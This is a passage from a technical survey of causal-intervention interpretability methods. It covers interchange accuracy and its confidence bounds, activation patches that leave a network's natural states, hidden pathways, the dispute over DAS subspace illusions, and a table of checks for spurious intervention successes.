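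High accuracy within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city, and its overall IIA was 14.3%. Within a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, the IIA was about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so even a subspace with no effect would score highly. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. High accuracy within a group is good evidence for an abstraction only if the group contains many pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

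### Confidence guarantees for measured fidelity

An IIA from a sample of pairs is an estimate, and experimenters often watch it while the tests run and stop when it looks good. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and attaches a guarantee to it. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

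$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. It does not allow the experimenter to stop early because of the results so far. For that, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks at them. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version.

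Asiaee tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One proposed abstraction was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated fidelity was 0.99, and the adaptive method certified that it was at least 0.90 after 64 tests. When the chance was 50%, the fidelity of the same abstraction was 0.69. A fidelity score therefore has little meaning without a description of the interventions used to measure it.

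The guarantee covers only sampling error. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from establishing whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure, and the method addresses only the estimate. A parasite feature with a high IIA could receive the same certificate as a variable that the network uses.

The method also works when an experimenter who has seen some failures tests more interventions like them. A plain average over these tests would underestimate the fidelity, so Asiaee gives less weight to interventions that the targeted sampling selects more often than the original distribution would. In the digit network, targeted sampling was better at finding failures but needed 131 tests instead of 64 to certify a good abstraction.

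## Checking whether an intervention leaves the model's natural states

An intervention can put a network in a state that no prompt produces. The output may then change through a mechanism that the network does not use on ordinary prompts, and an experimenter who sees the expected answer may mistake it for the normal one. This can happen even when the replacement value comes from a real prompt, because that value may never occur together with the values of the unpatched nodes. In the small model, $A = 0$ occurs on the corrupted prompt, but never with $u = 1$. Combining the two raises $B$ to 3, a value it takes on neither prompt.

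### Mixing natural values

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric argument for how easily this happens. Suppose that the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. One activation lies at the right edge, $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top edge, $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives

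$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat h - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt 2$$

which is outside the disc. They also prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every such mixture. Overwriting a node's whole vector keeps that vector natural, but the argument then applies to the network as a whole, with the patched node as one coordinate and all the other nodes as the other.

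Grant and colleagues measured the divergence for three methods in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the intervened vectors were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural vectors was. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because not all divergence matters.

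### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence from natural states is harmless to most claims when it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if $W$ is the next weight matrix and $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ to an activation $h$ doesn't change the matrix's output, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers depend only on the sign of a variable whose size usually rises with a second variable. Patching in a small positive value when the second variable is large creates an unnatural pair, but the output is the same as it would be with a larger positive value.

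Divergence can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct an example with three units:

$$g_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$g_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad g_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs "yes" if the units add up to more than zero. There are two natural "yes" vectors and two natural "no" vectors. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each "no" vector.

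| Vector | $h$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second "yes" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First "no" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second "no" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "no", patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second "no", patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

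Both patches produce a "yes", but the first does so only through $g_3$, which is zero on every natural vector. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched vector onto blends of natural "yes" vectors to see whether its effect survives. For the first patch, the projection gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and the sum falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the second patched vector projects to the same point, although it worked through $g_1$, which natural inputs also use. The network outputs "no" at that point even though it lies midway between two natural "yes" vectors, so the loss of an effect under projection is weak evidence of a hidden pathway.

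A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer and a number supplied by the context. When this number is below 0.75, the first patched vector still gives "yes", so testing only low values would not reveal the pathway. Between 0.75 and 1, the same vector gives the third answer, which no unpatched input gives in that range.

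Whether divergence from the model's natural states is a problem depends on the claim being made. In the small model, the hidden pathway $B$ distorts an explanation of the clean outcome but not a prediction of what deleting $A$ would do. Similarly, if an intervention on a subspace works through a hidden pathway, it can still show that the subspace can control the answer, but there is less reason to think the model ordinarily uses that subspace.

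To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains a DAS subspace. The algorithm under test determines which values its variables should have after the patch. The target $h_{CL}$ is the average of natural activations from inputs with those values, and the extra loss for a patched vector $\hat h$ is

$$\mathcal L_{CL} = \tfrac12\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

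In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight brought the patched vectors closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, replacing the usual loss with a version of the term restricted to the relevant dimensions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting subspaces generalised better to new classes. But the term penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, and an average of natural vectors may not behave like a natural vector, as the "yes" example shows.

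### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in the case of DAS, which trains a subspace to produce chosen answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it were not. The third carries the signal. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the diagonal between the first two units turns the difference of 4 in the first unit into a change of 2 in each, which gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$ and $y = 5$. This is the correct output for $x = 5$, even though the patch did not change the third unit. The parasite features described earlier are a more general case.

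Each MLP in GPT-2 Small projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the indirect object task. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which plays almost no part in the known circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, and how often the model then gave the other name.

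| What they patched | MLP: removed | MLP: switched | Stream: removed | Stream: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the node | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly favors the correct name. In the residual stream, all three of the larger patches work. No direction in the stream is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever does not affect the name movers' queries. The stream is a safer place to search because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective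 MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening on a trained direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention stopped working without its disconnected part. This offers another explanation for why edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

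Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the copying network, the connected part of the third unit's direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

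That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along its direction requires scaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But the diagonal also passes this version of the test, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test can therefore fail to tell the two apart in the copying network, although for a different reason from the one in the reply. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this network artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal take the role of the third unit.

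The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues treat a 4.2% switching rate as a null result, because GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They point out that a patch can remove half of a tiny logit difference without changing any answer. In the fact experiment, each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it could overfit that pair. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component responsible for half the logit difference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone, since three such components together could. They had also tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates.

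The two groups agree on more than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an IIA of 70% in the stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Geiger co-authored both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the published version of the original paper. That version adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. It remained unclear how often hidden pathways account for successful interventions, and how an experimenter could recognise them.

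### Planting hidden pathways

The second problem is hard to study because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this difficulty by adding hidden pathways themselves. Their units work like $B$ in the small model. Each one takes a weighted sum of the input to a later MLP and responds only above a threshold, which they set slightly higher than any value reached on the benchmark prompts. The units are inactive on those prompts, so they don't change the model's answers. An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the units enabled but not with them disabled.

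The experiments covered 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" as tasks. In three of the four kinds of pathway, single neurons leave their normal range. One of these kinds consists of new units, another drives one existing neuron, and the third drives 64 existing neurons. The fourth kind drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unnatural.

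Liu and Chen evaluate each detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher score.

Their own detector looks downstream of the patch. It records the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, reruns the intervention with every neuron clamped to that range, and measures how much support for the answer is lost:

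$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin} - \text{margin after clamping})}{\text{median margin on natural prompts}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. The margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer the intervention produced. In the small model, $B$ is 0 on both prompts. After $do(A = 0)$ on the clean prompt, clamping $B$ to 0 lowers the outcome from 3 to 0, so the entire outcome depended on unnatural activity in $B$.

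The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across models and tasks.

| Detector | Single neurons out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural vector at the patched node | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the patch's unnatural part to other natural vectors | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| How unusual later activity is, without clamping | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
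| Clamping later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activity onto similar natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the patched node was often worse than guessing at distinguishing patches that succeeded through the model's own mechanism from those that succeeded through the wrong one. Patches that used the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway while the model's own mechanism needed a larger change.

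Clamping scores high partly because clamping a new unit to its natural value of zero is almost the same as switching it off. The last column is the fairer test. In that column, range clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting first raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the score on Qwen's pronoun task stayed at 0.48. Scores for individual configurations are also unstable. Rerunning one on a different graphics card lowered the AUROC for clamping from 0.86 to 0.76.

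The benchmark also supports the concern about trained subspaces. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the more visible pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. These figures reflect how strong the planted units were, so they do not measure how common hidden pathways are. Amplifying a patch is also risky. When directions trained before the planting were applied at 0.2 to 4 times their usual strength, 31% to 77% of their pronoun successes depended mostly on the visible pathways.

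Penalizing unnatural downstream activity during training cut the share in GPT-2's pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty lowered its success rate, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mostly from the visible planted pathways.

### Unmodified models

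Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in standard interventions when no pathways had been planted. For every standard method, model and task, at most 0.8% of successful interventions lost more than a typical natural margin under clamping, and none did when the whole activation was patched.

They then prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation or the direction it had first found. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times without relying on out-of-range neurons. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

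Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns lost more than a typical margin under clamping. All of them came from patches at the final token after layer 20 that drove normally active neurons, rather than silent ones, beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because an unmodified model has no switch that would confirm the mechanism, and later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

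The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about individual neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

### Checks to run

Some of these checks take only a few extra forward passes. *reward-lens* includes one that measures how far a patched activation lies from natural activations, adjusting for how much the natural ones vary in each direction. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. The library's author calls this a partial mitigation. The benchmark gives a good reason for caution, since a patch can work through a hidden pathway without lying far from natural activations.

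Clamping is the most informative check in the benchmark, but it requires an estimate of the natural range of activations. Liu and Chen estimated these ranges from the same templated prompts they intervened on, and a separate set of prompts would be a stricter reference. They applied the check only to MLP neurons at the final position.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the patched vector with natural ones at that node | It lies far from all of them | Hidden pathways that a natural-looking vector activates |
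| Patch the whole component as well as the subspace | Only the subspace has an effect | Hidden pathways that both patches activate |
| Remove the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores | The effect disappears | Spurious directions whose parts all reach the output, such as parasite features |
| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | The answer changes back | Unnatural combinations, and pathways through attention or other positions |
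| Repeat the intervention on new prompts and in new contexts | The effect changes | Contexts nobody tried, and hidden pathways that work in all of them |
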